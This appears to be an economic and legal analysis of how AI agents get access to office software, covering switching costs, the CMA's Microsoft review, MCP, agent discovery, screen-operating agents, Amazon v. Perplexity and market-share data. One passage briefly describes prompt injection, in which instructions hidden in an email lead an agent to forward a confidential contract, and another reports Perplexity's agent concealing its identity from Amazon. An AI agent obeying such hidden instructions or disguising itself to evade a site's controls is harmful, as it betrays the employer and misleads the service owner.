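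None of these figures covers how the same employees use other assistants. An employer that pays for both Copilot and Claude could count how many contract renewals staff handle with each, and how often they start in one and finish in the other. If staff used Copilot for quick questions because it was already open in Outlook, but took difficult renewals to Claude, Copilot could have more daily users even though staff used Claude for the more valuable work. Copilot's high count of daily users would then reflect its placement in Outlook more than its quality.

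Selling the assistant also lets Microsoft choose which model handles each request. In October, 90% of Copilot queries used a setting that picks a model automatically according to quality, speed and cost. The setting chooses among models from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nadella told investors that in this system "every model is substitutable". A model maker that supplies Copilot can therefore lose some of its requests to a cheaper model even if no customer decides to switch.

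## Why customers stay with a supplier, and whether agents make leaving easier

An employer that dislikes Microsoft's terms for outside agents can threaten to move to another office suite, but the threat is credible only if the employer could accept the resulting loss of money, time, data or function. Economists call these losses switching costs. When they are high, Microsoft can keep a customer even if a rival has a better suite or gives agents easier access.

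### What it costs to leave an office suite

Moving files is the most visible cost of switching suppliers and often the smallest. Google Docs and LibreOffice, a free office suite, both open Word documents, though a long contract may lose its clause numbering or comments. Spreadsheets cause more trouble because some contain macros, small programs that staff wrote for Excel and that other software may not run. The employer has to find the broken macros before they cause errors in work that customers or auditors see.

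Workflows are harder to move than files. The sales manager's employer might have a form that sends each discount request to the finance director, stores the answer in SharePoint and posts it in Teams. A rival suite can hold the same information, but somebody would have to rebuild the links between the steps, and the person who made them may have left.

Staff also use Entra ID to sign in to software from other companies. An employer that drops it has to reconnect the payroll system, the customer records and everything else that uses that login. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which campaigns for changes to licensing terms, told the CMA that Microsoft had made this harder than necessary (CFSL, 2026). Many employers still run Active Directory, Microsoft's older sign-in system. According to the coalition, Entra ID works fully with Active Directory through links that Microsoft does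 not offer to competitors. Microsoft also includes Entra ID in its main enterprise plans, along with Intune, which manages staff laptops and phones, so a rival's product looks like an extra expense.

CFSL overstates the resulting barriers when it calls them "insurmountable". Tens of thousands of organisations use the rival identity service Okta, and Microsoft points out that many of them use it to sign in to Microsoft 365. But these customers have replaced one Microsoft product and kept the others. They show that an employer can change its login system, but are much weaker evidence that it can change its email system.

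The cost of training includes slower work as well as courses. If 300 employees each lost one day to the switch, and a day's work cost the employer $250, the lost time would cost $75,000.

Contracts mostly affect when a customer can leave. An employer one year into a three-year agreement, paying $25 per user per month for 300 staff, would still owe $180,000 for the remaining two years if it left. Waiting for the agreement to end avoids that payment, but if the move takes nine months and managers first discuss it six months before renewal, they will probably have to renew. Some organisations buy through collective agreements. Jisc, which provides digital infrastructure to British universities and colleges, is involved in a Microsoft agreement for the whole education sector. A university that left on its own could lose the sector's bargaining power.

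The last part of the cost depends on other companies. If the customer's lawyers mark up contracts in Word, the sales manager needs software that preserves every tracked change. The employer can't retrain those lawyers as it can its own staff.

Moving one department at a time spreads the expense but creates a new one. While sales uses Google Calendar and finance uses Outlook, an agent scheduling a meeting between them has to search both calendars. That gives employers a reason to move everybody at once, which is riskier, or not to move at all.

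Leaving a supplier is sometimes hard because its products work well together. An employer that leaves Microsoft loses a single place to manage logins, devices and documents. A customer who stays because it values that convenience is no more trapped than one who stays for any other useful feature. The competition problem arises when Microsoft makes leaving harder in ways that it could stop without making its products worse, such as by keeping a link to Active Directory for itself.

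### What the British evidence can show

On 16 October 2026, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft and attributed the company's strength to "the barriers customers face when switching" (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). According to *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026), these barriers include Microsoft's commercial practices and the advantages of integration. The CMA said more than one million businesses and public bodies use Microsoft's business software (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

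Neither that number nor Gartner's estimate of a 77% share of online office suites measures switching costs, since a supplier can also keep a large share because customers like the product. Microsoft made this argument in its reply to the proposal, saying that the CMA should not treat commercial success as evidence of entrenched power (EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) summarises the reply). The objection is fair, because customers renew whether they are satisfied or trapped.

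Telling them apart would require knowing how many organisations seriously considered leaving, how many left, and what stopped the rest. The CMA appointed Jigsaw Research to ask Microsoft's UK customers about part of this. According to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), the research covers how customers choose business software, which alternatives they have and whether they could switch. Because the research is qualitative, it can explain why a particular finance department gave up on a move but can't give a reliable switching rate for a million organisations.

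If 2% of employers changed suites each year, that low rate might reflect high switching costs, or it might mean that Microsoft improved its offer whenever a customer threatened to leave. Records of negotiations would help distinguish these explanations. An employer that used a serious quote from Google to win a large discount could credibly threaten to leave, even though it stayed.

Microsoft told the CMA that Google Workspace "competes vigorously" with its suite, while Google (2026) wrote that Microsoft controls the primary software ecosystem that British customers use. Each company had an interest in making the other look strong. *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation*, from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Google Workspace has long been gaining share and that Microsoft's position is therefore "hardly entrenched". But share gains can come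 from new companies that never used Microsoft and so had no switching costs.

Microsoft's most specific evidence comes from Okta. Microsoft told the CMA that Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace "are both used by 48% of Okta's customers". This could mean that 48% of customers use each suite, in which case the two groups might not overlap at all. It could also mean that 48% use both, in which case nearly half of Okta's customers are *multi-homing*, meaning that they use competing products side by side.

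Even on the second reading, the figure would not show that switching is easy. Okta's customers have already bought their login system from an independent supplier, so they are more likely than other employers to mix products. The figure also counts organisations and doesn't measure how much they use each suite. A company with 280 people on Microsoft 365 and 20 designers on Google Workspace would count as having both. It could close the Google accounts in a week, but moving the other 280 people might take a year.

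Multi-homing does make a later move somewhat easier, because the employer already has a contract with the second supplier and some staff who know its software. It helps an outside agent less, because if the finance director's message is in Teams, the agent can't find it through the second suite that the design department uses.

### How a German state left Microsoft's office software

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to accept these costs to save money and depend less on a single foreign supplier. It announced in 2021 that it would move to open-source software, which anyone may inspect and modify, and in April 2024 its cabinet made LibreOffice the standard on about 30,000 government computers.

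The email move took about six months. By October 2025 the state had transferred more than 40,000 mailboxes, containing over 100 million messages and calendar entries, from Microsoft's Exchange and Outlook to Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. Delays and outages disrupted work during the transfer, and Dirk Schrödter, the digital minister, apologised to staff.

In December 2025 the state government reported that nearly 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. The rest still needed Word or Excel because specialised government programs depended on them. The government expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend €9 million that year on further conversion and development.

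On those figures, the 2026 spending would pay for itself in just over seven months, but they leave out earlier years' spending and the time staff lost. If 30,000 employees each lost two days, at €300 a day, the cost would be €18 million, which is more than the first year's saving. The state would still save money overall within a few years if the new software works about as well.

A large organisation can therefore leave and take its old messages with it. Replacing the specialised programs took longer, which fits the view that workflows tie customers to a supplier more than files do. The case is a poor guide for a company of 300 people, which has no public IT provider to run the project and no political goal that would justify a difficult year. A completed move can also be reversed. Munich spent about ten years moving some 15,000 computers to Linux, an open-source operating system, but its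 council voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

### When the agent becomes hard to leave

An agent could make it easier to switch office suites. A sales manager can use the same sentence to ask Claude for an email thread whether the thread is in Outlook or Gmail. The manager then has less to relearn after a switch, but depends more on Claude.

A new agent would start without the stored information, instructions, workflows and permissions that the old one had. After a year of handling renewals, an agent may have recorded that one customer wants every contract in two languages and that another never answers on Fridays. The manager who uses it has written instructions for it and corrected them after mistakes. Colleagues have built a shared workflow in which the agent drafts, the finance director approves and the agent sends. An administrator has decided which folders it may open.

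How much of it the employer can take along varies:

| What has built up around the agent | What the employer can take | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Usually a downloadable copy, sometimes only through an administrator | Finding the useful parts |
| Memory | Often a text summary | Checking it, and adding what the summary left out |
| Written instructions | The text itself | Testing it with the new model |
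| Workflows from an agent-building tool | Often a file that only the same supplier's products can run | Most of the workflow |
| Permissions | A list of what the old agent could open | Every approval |

OpenAI lets individual ChatGPT users download their chats. Anthropic lets people see and edit what Claude remembers, and new users can ask another assistant to write out its memories, then paste the text into Claude. Company administrators can export employees' Copilot conversations with Microsoft's tools for legal searches. Companies can also export the agents they build in Copilot Studio as packages, but these are meant for other Microsoft environments, and Claude can't run them.

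Permissions can't move from one agent to another because Entra ID issues each access token to one particular application. This is sensible, since an employer wouldn't want its approval of Claude to pass automatically to any other program, but it means the security review starts again when the employer switches agents.

An employer can copy its instructions to a new agent, but the new model may respond differently to the same words. Told to "flag unusual discounts," one agent may flag a 6% discount while another ignores anything below 20%. An employer that tested its old agent on 100 past renewals should repeat the test with the new one, and somebody has to read the results.

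Memory can make a supplier harder to replace even when its model is no better than anyone else's. In the earlier bargaining example, a maker got 16.7 out of 100 when a rival's model was identical, and 23.3 when the rival's model was worth only 80. A year of memory could create the same gap in value between two equally capable models.

This advantage goes to whichever company stores the memory, which could be the model maker, such as Anthropic, or the surface owner, such as Microsoft with Work IQ. An employer can avoid much of the problem by keeping important facts and instructions in its own documents, where any approved agent can read them. The customer's preference for two languages, for example, belongs in the customer record anyway.

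This kind of lock-in is probably still weaker than lock-in to an office suite. Few companies have used agents for as long as they have used Outlook, and a summary of the information an agent has gathered about a sales manager may fit on a few pages. It will matter more as companies hand whole processes to agents, because a long workflow contains many small corrections that nobody wrote down.

### Can AI do the moving?

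Microsoft and ITIF both argue that AI weakens the position of established office software. Microsoft told the CMA that small teams can now build sophisticated products that compete directly with established ones. ITIF's examples include Lex for writing, Quadratic for spreadsheets, Gamma for slides and Fyxer for email.

These arguments are about making alternatives, but an employer can have many alternatives and still find it expensive to leave. Some of the new products don't replace the suite. Fyxer, for instance, sorts messages and drafts replies inside a user's existing Outlook or Gmail account, so its customers still need a mailbox from Microsoft or Google.

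A stronger version of the argument is that AI can do the migration itself. Microsoft makes this claim about cloud computing. Its *Fact sheet* for the CMA describes investment in AI that helps customers move their workloads, the programs and data they run on rented computers. AI should help customers move between office software in a similar way. An AI model can read an old Excel macro, work out what it does and write a new version for Google Sheets. It can then run both versions on the same figures and compare the results.

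Software companies have already done large migrations like this. Airbnb used language models to rewrite nearly 3,500 files of test code for a newer testing system. Its engineers reported in 2025 that the job took six weeks, compared with the year and a half they had expected it to take by hand. The automated process completed 97% of the files, and engineers finished the rest.

Airbnb could run each new file and see at once whether it worked. Most offices can't check their documents this way, because a contract with one wrong clause number still opens normally. If an employer converts 200,000 documents and 99.9% come out right, 200 are wrong and nobody knows which ones. Such errors hardly matter in old newsletters, but the employer should keep the originals of signed contracts in a fixed format, such as PDF, and convert only the documents that staff still edit.

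The migration tool also has to export the data, and Microsoft's interfaces limit how fast it can copy a mailbox. A better model can't raise that limit or shorten a three-year agreement.

Here is what AI might save the 300-person employer, using invented but plausible costs:

| Part of the move | By hand | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Converting and checking files | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Rebuilding workflows | $60,000 | $20,000 |
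| Logins and security | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Training and slower work | $75,000 | $60,000 |
| Paying for both suites for two months | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $210,000 | $130,000 |

AI cuts the first two items by more than two thirds but the total by only 38%, because most of the remaining cost comes from people learning new habits and checking security. If the rival suite were $5 cheaper per user per month, the employer would save $18,000 a year. The move would take almost 12 years to pay for itself if done by hand and more than seven if done with AI, so few finance directors would approve either.

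The result changes if the employer moves to get a better agent. Suppose the rival suite costs the same but allows an agent worth an extra $25 per user per month, or $90,000 a year in total. The move then pays for itself in 28 months if done by hand, or in about 17 months with AI. Both periods fit within a three-year agreement, though moving by hand leaves little room for delays.

Microsoft could respond by giving that agent the same access in its own suite, which would remove the employer's reason to leave. Cheaper migration can therefore help outside agents even if few employers migrate. In the bargaining example, Microsoft's share was 50 when switching cost more than the agent was worth, and 26.7 when switching cost 30. The employer has to convince Microsoft that it could leave, and a successful trial in one department would do that better than a low quote from a migration company.

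## Common standards, screen-operating agents and exported data

An employer that can't realistically leave Microsoft 365 may still be able to get around Microsoft's terms for outside agents. It could rely on standards that many software companies share, let an agent operate Outlook through the screen, as an employee does, or copy its email and contracts into its own database.

### Who runs MCP

Anthropic started MCP in 2024 but no longer owns it. It donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 9 December 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). The new foundation's top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) lists Salesforce, SAP, Oracle and Snowflake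 in the lower tiers. According to David Nalley, who chairs the governing board and works for Amazon Web Services, another 97 companies had joined by February (*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, 2026). The engineers who maintained the protocol before the move still write it, and the board does not.

Surface owners and model makers therefore both have a say in the foundation, and neither group can easily turn MCP against the other. Both groups also use MCP. SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation to be new home for MCP* lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted it, and reports more than 10,000 servers. The server count is a poor measure of access, because it includes servers that only report the weather as well as servers that can open a company's mail.

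MCP saves developers a lot of work. Connecting each of 20 agents separately to each of 50 workplace products would take 1,000 connections. With MCP, developers need only 20 clients and 50 servers.

But MCP only specifies the form of requests and replies. An owner can follow it exactly and still let agents read mail but not send it, limit them to one request a minute, or charge for every request. Slack has an MCP server but still forbids outside companies from keeping copies of its messages. Each owner can also close its own server, although nobody can withdraw the protocol itself, since anyone may use it.

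A common format also makes agents easier to replace. In the earlier bargaining example, the surface owner's share rose from 50 to 66.7 when a second maker offered an identical model. If MCP lets an employer try a second agent in an afternoon, the company that provides the mailbox benefits from the competition between agents. This may help explain why Microsoft, Google and Salesforce support a standard that a rival started.

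### Agentic Resource Discovery

MCP connects an agent to a known server. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a draft standard for finding new ones. A company publishes descriptions of its tools and agents, and search services index them. An agent can then search an index during a job and connect to what it finds. According to Salesforce, ARD lets an agent find where the right capability is, determine which one to use and check whether it is safe to connect to.

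Suppose the sales manager asks for a credit check on the customer before renewing the contract, and nobody has connected the agent to a credit service. With ARD, the agent could look for one that the employer has approved. ARD would be much less useful for finding the email thread, because the agent already knows that the thread is in Outlook and needs permission to access it.

Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* reports that eleven companies published the draft on 17 June 2026. They include Google, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, Salesforce, the data companies Snowflake and Databricks, and ServiceNow, which sells software for handling internal requests. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

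Companies that own business software have good reasons to support ARD, because it helps agents built elsewhere find their products and gives customers a way to keep track of agents. Salesforce warns that when teams build agents on different platforms, IT managers lose control of them. Snowflake's *Exploring Agent Discovery* (2026) describes the similar problem of finding all the agents available to an employee from whichever program the employee is using.

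Search services also have power over what agents find. Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, told InfoQ (2026) that there would be many such services, each defined by "what it indexes, whom it serves, and how it ranks". If the employer used a Microsoft-run service that ranked Copilot's search tool above a plain tool for reading mail, Claude might request the thread through Copilot.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their own directories of connectors and decide what to list in them. ARD could move some of that choice to search services that other companies run, which might make OpenAI and Anthropic wary of it. But it would also spare them some of the work of adding thousands of small products one by one. Neither company was in the group at launch, but that is weak evidence that they oppose ARD, because its licence lets anyone use the draft without joining.

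By July, GitHub had added a feature to its Copilot for programmers that uses ARD to find suitable tools during a task, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had released a search tool that uses it. Both companies helped write the draft, so their products show that ARD can work but not that there is much demand for it elsewhere. InfoQ also noted that the value of these search systems depends on the quality of the tools and what access to them costs. Even if a product is listed in an index, its owner can still refuse an agent access.

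### Agents that operate the screen

A screen-operating agent takes a screenshot and sends it to an AI model, which decides where to click or what to type. The agent carries out that action, takes another screenshot and repeats until the task is finished. It needs no API or connector. If it works in the sales manager's own session, it can use nearly everything the manager can, including features that Microsoft has never offered to outside developers.

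These agents have improved quickly. OSWorld, a test published in 2024, consists of 369 computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or sorting email. People completed about 72% of them, and the best AI model at the time completed 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test, and stronger models now exist. So lack of skill is no longer the main obstacle on short tasks.

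The contract renewal is harder than most of these tasks because it has many parts. An agent that completed each of seven parts correctly 95% of the time, and never noticed its own mistakes, would get the whole job right about 70% of the time. The test relies heavily on free programs such as LibreOffice and Thunderbird, so an employer that uses Outlook and Salesforce should run its own trial.

Working through the screen is usually slower and more expensive than using an API, because the model has to look at a new picture after almost every click. Here is a comparison for one renewal, with invented but plausible figures:

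| | Through an API | Through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 50 requests | 150 clicks and text entries |
| Time | Under 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Material the model reads | 100,000 tokens | 750,000 tokens |
| Cost of the model at $3 per million tokens | $0.30 | $2.25 |
| Microsoft's basic charge for access | $0.05 | None |
| Total | $0.35 | $2.25 |

On these figures, Microsoft could raise its charge from 5 cents to $1.95 per renewal before it became cheaper for the agent to operate the screen. If the price of using the model fell by 90%, that ceiling would drop to about 20 cents. Cheaper models therefore limit what a surface owner can charge for its API, as long as the owner can't also block agents from operating the screen.

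Microsoft can already charge for some of this use, because its licensing terms require customers to buy a separate "unattended" licence for software robots that run its Office programs with nobody present. That requirement would probably apply to an agent that handles renewals overnight, but not to one that works while the sales manager watches.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of whether an owner can keep such agents out concerns shopping. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, but Perplexity released the browser anyway.

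In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that agents must act openly in its store, and accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Google's Chrome. Browsers send websites a short text that identifies them. Perplexity chose not to disclose in this text that an agent was at work. Doing so would have let Amazon block the agent. If an agent identifies itself, a website's owner can shut it out, and if it doesn't, the owner can call it deceptive.

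Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had a helpful precedent, described in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that Facebook could withdraw access from a company called Power Ventures, even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 a district judge called Amazon's case close but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

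On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is only a tool. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed that the company gained access, without examining the point.

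The court also had to read the law narrowly because it is mainly a criminal statute. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The court was not persuaded that Amazon would suffer much harm. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the August ruling may give AI developers some protection. But that protection is narrow, since Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents and that Amazon could still control access through the terms its customers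 accept.

Amazon has since invoked those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse.

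Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) notes that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, and that an agent that goes straight to a product may skip the sponsored ones. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. A surface owner faces a similar loss if an agent opens Outlook and bypasses the Copilot button.

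Muse may also have a weaker legal defence than Comet. It runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machines may contact Amazon's directly, and the August ruling depended on Perplexity's machines not doing so. The same distinction could matter in offices, where an agent running on the sales manager's laptop is probably safer under this law than one that logs in to Outlook from its maker's data centre.

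### Can an owner keep agents out?

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) argue that software owners will lose control over access to their services. They point out that open APIs are expensive to build and that market leaders have little reason to offer APIs that would help customers leave. But agents can translate between data formats and use interfaces designed for people, which makes connecting two services much cheaper and, in their words, "effectively unavoidable", even if one owner objects. They expect this to weaken monopolies, and they urge AI researchers to support it while dealing with the security risks, legal friction and poorly maintained software it could bring.

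They are probably right that the technical cost is falling, given the progress on OSWorld and the use of AI to convert old files and programs. The claim of "unavoidable" is weaker, since Amazon blocked Muse without first winning in court. An agent maker can try to disguise its agent better, but the owner can then improve its detection. A large company like Meta can afford such a contest for years, but a start-up whose agent breaks every few weeks will lose its customers.

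Microsoft has more ways to block agents than an online shop does. Everyone who opens Outlook at the sales manager's company signs in through Entra ID, which can refuse any computer that the company doesn't manage. Microsoft also makes the Windows operating system and the Edge browser, so it could restrict agents there too. It would have to be careful, because blind employees use software that reads the screen and presses buttons much as agents do.

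But Microsoft would be acting against a customer that pays for every account. If the employer's administrator has approved Claude on company laptops, Microsoft can hardly claim to be protecting the employer from an intruder. It could still cite its contract, and few employers would build an important process on a method that their main software supplier forbids.

An API also suits employers because it lets them limit what an agent may do. A screen-operating agent working in a manager's session can do whatever the manager can, and the log may show its actions as the manager's. That access is dangerous if someone hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them, for example by forwarding a confidential contract. Employers can reduce the danger by giving the agent a separate account with few permissions, but they may need another licence for it.

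Even if Marro and Torr are right that software owners can't keep agents out, customers might just come to depend on an agent instead. A company that relies on a single agent to connect all its software would find that agent hard to replace. This objection is weaker if the company can run a capable open model itself.

### Copying the data out

An employer can avoid both the API and the screen for some tasks by keeping its own copy of its data. Microsoft's mail service can copy each message to an outside archive as the message arrives. Microsoft also sells a bulk export service, Microsoft Graph Data Connect, for email, calendars and other records, but it delivers them to storage in Microsoft's cloud. Many companies already combine sales and finance records in a database from Snowflake or Databricks, and could connect any agent to it.

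Storage itself is cheap. If each of the 300 employees had 10 gigabytes of email, storing all 3,000 gigabytes would cost about $70 a month at typical cloud prices.

Keeping permissions up to date costs more, because the employer's copy has the same problem as a synced connector's copy. The employer can avoid most of this work by copying only what a particular job needs. A table with each customer's price, notice period and renewal date would cover much of the renewal task, and the whole sales team could be allowed to read it.

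How much an out-of-date copy matters depends on the information. The price in a yearly contract will almost certainly be the same tomorrow. The finance director's message about discounts was a week old, so a nightly copy would have included it. But a free half hour in the calendar may be booked within minutes.

The agent also can't act through an exported copy. It can use the copy to write the new contract, but it needs another route to send the contract, book a meeting or update the customer record.

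The surface owner can make exporting harder by charging more for it, slowing it down or banning it in its terms, as Slack does for outside search companies. Stopping future exports doesn't remove the data a customer already has, but some of that data goes out of date quickly. If Microsoft ended exports tomorrow, the employer's table of contract terms would stay useful for months, but its copy of the calendar would be useless by the end of the week.

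### What each route covers in the contract renewal

| Part of the job | MCP connection | Screen | Exported copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the email thread | Yes, if Microsoft offers the tool | Yes | Yes, up to the last export |
| Read the signed contract | Yes, except some encrypted files | Usually, though some protected files block screenshots | Yes |
| Check the customer record | Yes, if Salesforce allows it | Yes | Yes, up to the last export |
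| Find the discount limit in the chat | Yes, if the tool covers that chat | Yes, if the agent looks in the right channel | Yes, if the export includes chats |
| Find a free half hour | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Draft the contract and email | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the agent's own program |
| Send them | Only if Microsoft's and the employer's rules allow it | Yes, unless Microsoft or the employer blocks it | No |

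ARD has no column because it helps an agent find a connection but gives it no access.

The exported copy works better in this example than the last row suggests. The sales manager has to approve the contract before it goes out anyway, so pressing send takes only a few more seconds. The manager can check the calendar in less than a minute. An employer could therefore get most of the agent's benefit without giving it live access to Microsoft 365.

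That would not work for a job such as sending 500 payment reminders a day and updating the customer record after each reply. Someone would have to press send 500 times, and a copy exported the night before would not show which customers had paid that morning. As employers let agents do more without a person approving each step, live access will become more valuable, and an exported copy will give employers less bargaining power against Microsoft.

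## How model makers have fared without an office suite

The Autorité de la concurrence credited Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 84% of the AI agent market in May 2026. Of the three, only Google owns an established office suite. But the 84% is a share of users, including private users and people who pay nothing, so the success of OpenAI and Anthropic may contradict the surface thesis less than it seems to.

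### What the 84% counts

The Autorité cites the French technology site 01net, which reported data from Sensor Tower. Sensor Tower (2026) counts the unique users of each assistant across its mobile app and the web. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports more than 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each count by that assistant's market share gives a total of about 2.4 billion. Someone who used both ChatGPT and Claude in May probably counts twice in that total.

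The shares also depend on whose figures are used and what they measure. Google reported more than 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May. Using that figure instead of Sensor Tower's would raise Gemini's share from 28% to 34%. Claude would drop out of the top three if the shares measured time spent instead of users. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026.

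None of these measures captures office work well. A count of visitors would miss an agent that handles renewals overnight through an API, because the agent opens neither an app nor a website. The count would probably also miss a manager who clicks the Copilot button in Outlook.

### What American businesses pay for

Business payments are a better guide to workplace use. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks what more than 85,000 American businesses spend on AI. Its AI Index counts a business as a supplier's customer if it paid that supplier anything during the month.

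| Share of businesses on Ramp that paid | January 2026 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.5% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| OpenAI | 35.9% | 32.3% | 40.6% |
| Google | 4.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Any AI supplier | 46.8% | Not given | 55.9% |

The January figures come from *Anthropic's breakout month* by Ara Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist. The April figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and the September figures from Ramp (2026). Ramp changed its method in June (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, 2026), so part of the rise since April may be due to that change.

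The ranking among the general public is very different. EMARKETER expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026). DeepSeek does well on time spent, but only 0.3% of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for it.

Ramp acknowledges that its index misses free tools and personal accounts that employees use for work. It can also miss assistants bundled into a larger bill. A company that uses Gemini because it comes with Google Workspace makes a single payment for the suite, and Ramp's September table has no row for Google or Microsoft. The index is therefore weakest at measuring the advantage that the surface thesis predicts. It also weights a company that pays $20 a month and one that pays $2 million equally.

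Ramp has separate data on how much businesses that use its cost-tracking product spend on each supplier's tokens. It warns that this group isn't representative of all AI spending on its platform. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic received 60.5% of the group's token spending, OpenAI 35.1% and Google 1.9%. OpenAI's share had been 44.2% four weeks earlier, so one week's figures are not a reliable guide to longer-term shares.

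The same four weeks show why usage alone doesn't show who profits. OpenAI's share of tokens fell only from 40.2% to 37.2%, but the average price its customers paid per token fell by 42%, and its share of spending fell by a much larger proportion than its share of tokens.

### Four positions

If the surface thesis is right, Google and Microsoft, which own office suites, should do better from agents than OpenAI and Anthropic, and firms with neither a suite nor a frontier model should do worst.

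| Position | Firm | Business customers | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model and suite | Google | 4.5% of businesses on Ramp, January 2026 | Not published for workplace AI | Not published for workplace AI |
| Suite, and relies partly on others' models | Microsoft | Over 30 million Copilot seats, July 2026 | $6.5 to $10.8 billion a year for Copilot, estimated from seats and prices | Not published for Copilot |
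| Frontier model, no established suite | OpenAI | 40.6% of businesses on Ramp, September 2026 | About $2 billion a month, March 2026 | No comparable figure |
| Frontier model, no established suite | Anthropic | 43.8% of businesses on Ramp, September 2026 | $17 billion, third quarter of 2026 | −3%, or 15% after adjustments |
| Neither | Glean | No comparable figure | Over $200 million a year, December 2025 | Not published |
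| Neither | Perplexity | No comparable figure | Close to $200 million a year in press reports, September 2025 | Not published |

The revenue figures measure different things. OpenAI's and Anthropic's include coding, and OpenAI's also includes revenue from millions of private subscribers. Glean's and Perplexity's are *annual recurring revenue*, which is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nothing changed.

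If owning an office suite is decisive, Google should be the strongest of the six, because it owns one and makes its own model. Its small share of token spending counts somewhat against the thesis. Ramp also found in November that the share of cached tokens in Google's usage was less than half that of its peers. Cached tokens are material that a model has already processed and can reuse at lower cost. Agents use a lot of them because they return to the same documents at every step, so Ramp takes the gap as a sign that Google lags in agentic work. But these data may not include agents inside Gmail. Alphabet, Google's parent company, combines revenue from Workspace with revenue from renting out computing power, so its accounts don't show what Gemini earns in offices either.

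The evidence on Microsoft is mixed. Even at full list price, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $2.7 billion a quarter, less than a sixth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Microsoft is much more profitable, though. In the quarter to September 2025, the division that contains Office, LinkedIn and its business applications kept about 60% of its revenue as operating profit. Most of that profit comes from software that people were buying long before agents existed, so it is weak evidence of who gains from agents.

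Microsoft also earns money from agents that have nothing to do with Outlook. It held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and a month later Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft's profits rise because of AI, that alone won't show that owning Outlook was the reason.

Glean and Perplexity rent models from companies that sell competing agents (the Autorité names Perplexity as a user of Anthropic's models), and they also need software owners to give them access. They are much smaller than the model makers; Anthropic, for example, took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Their smaller size fits both theses, because each predicts that a firm without the scarce asset will struggle.

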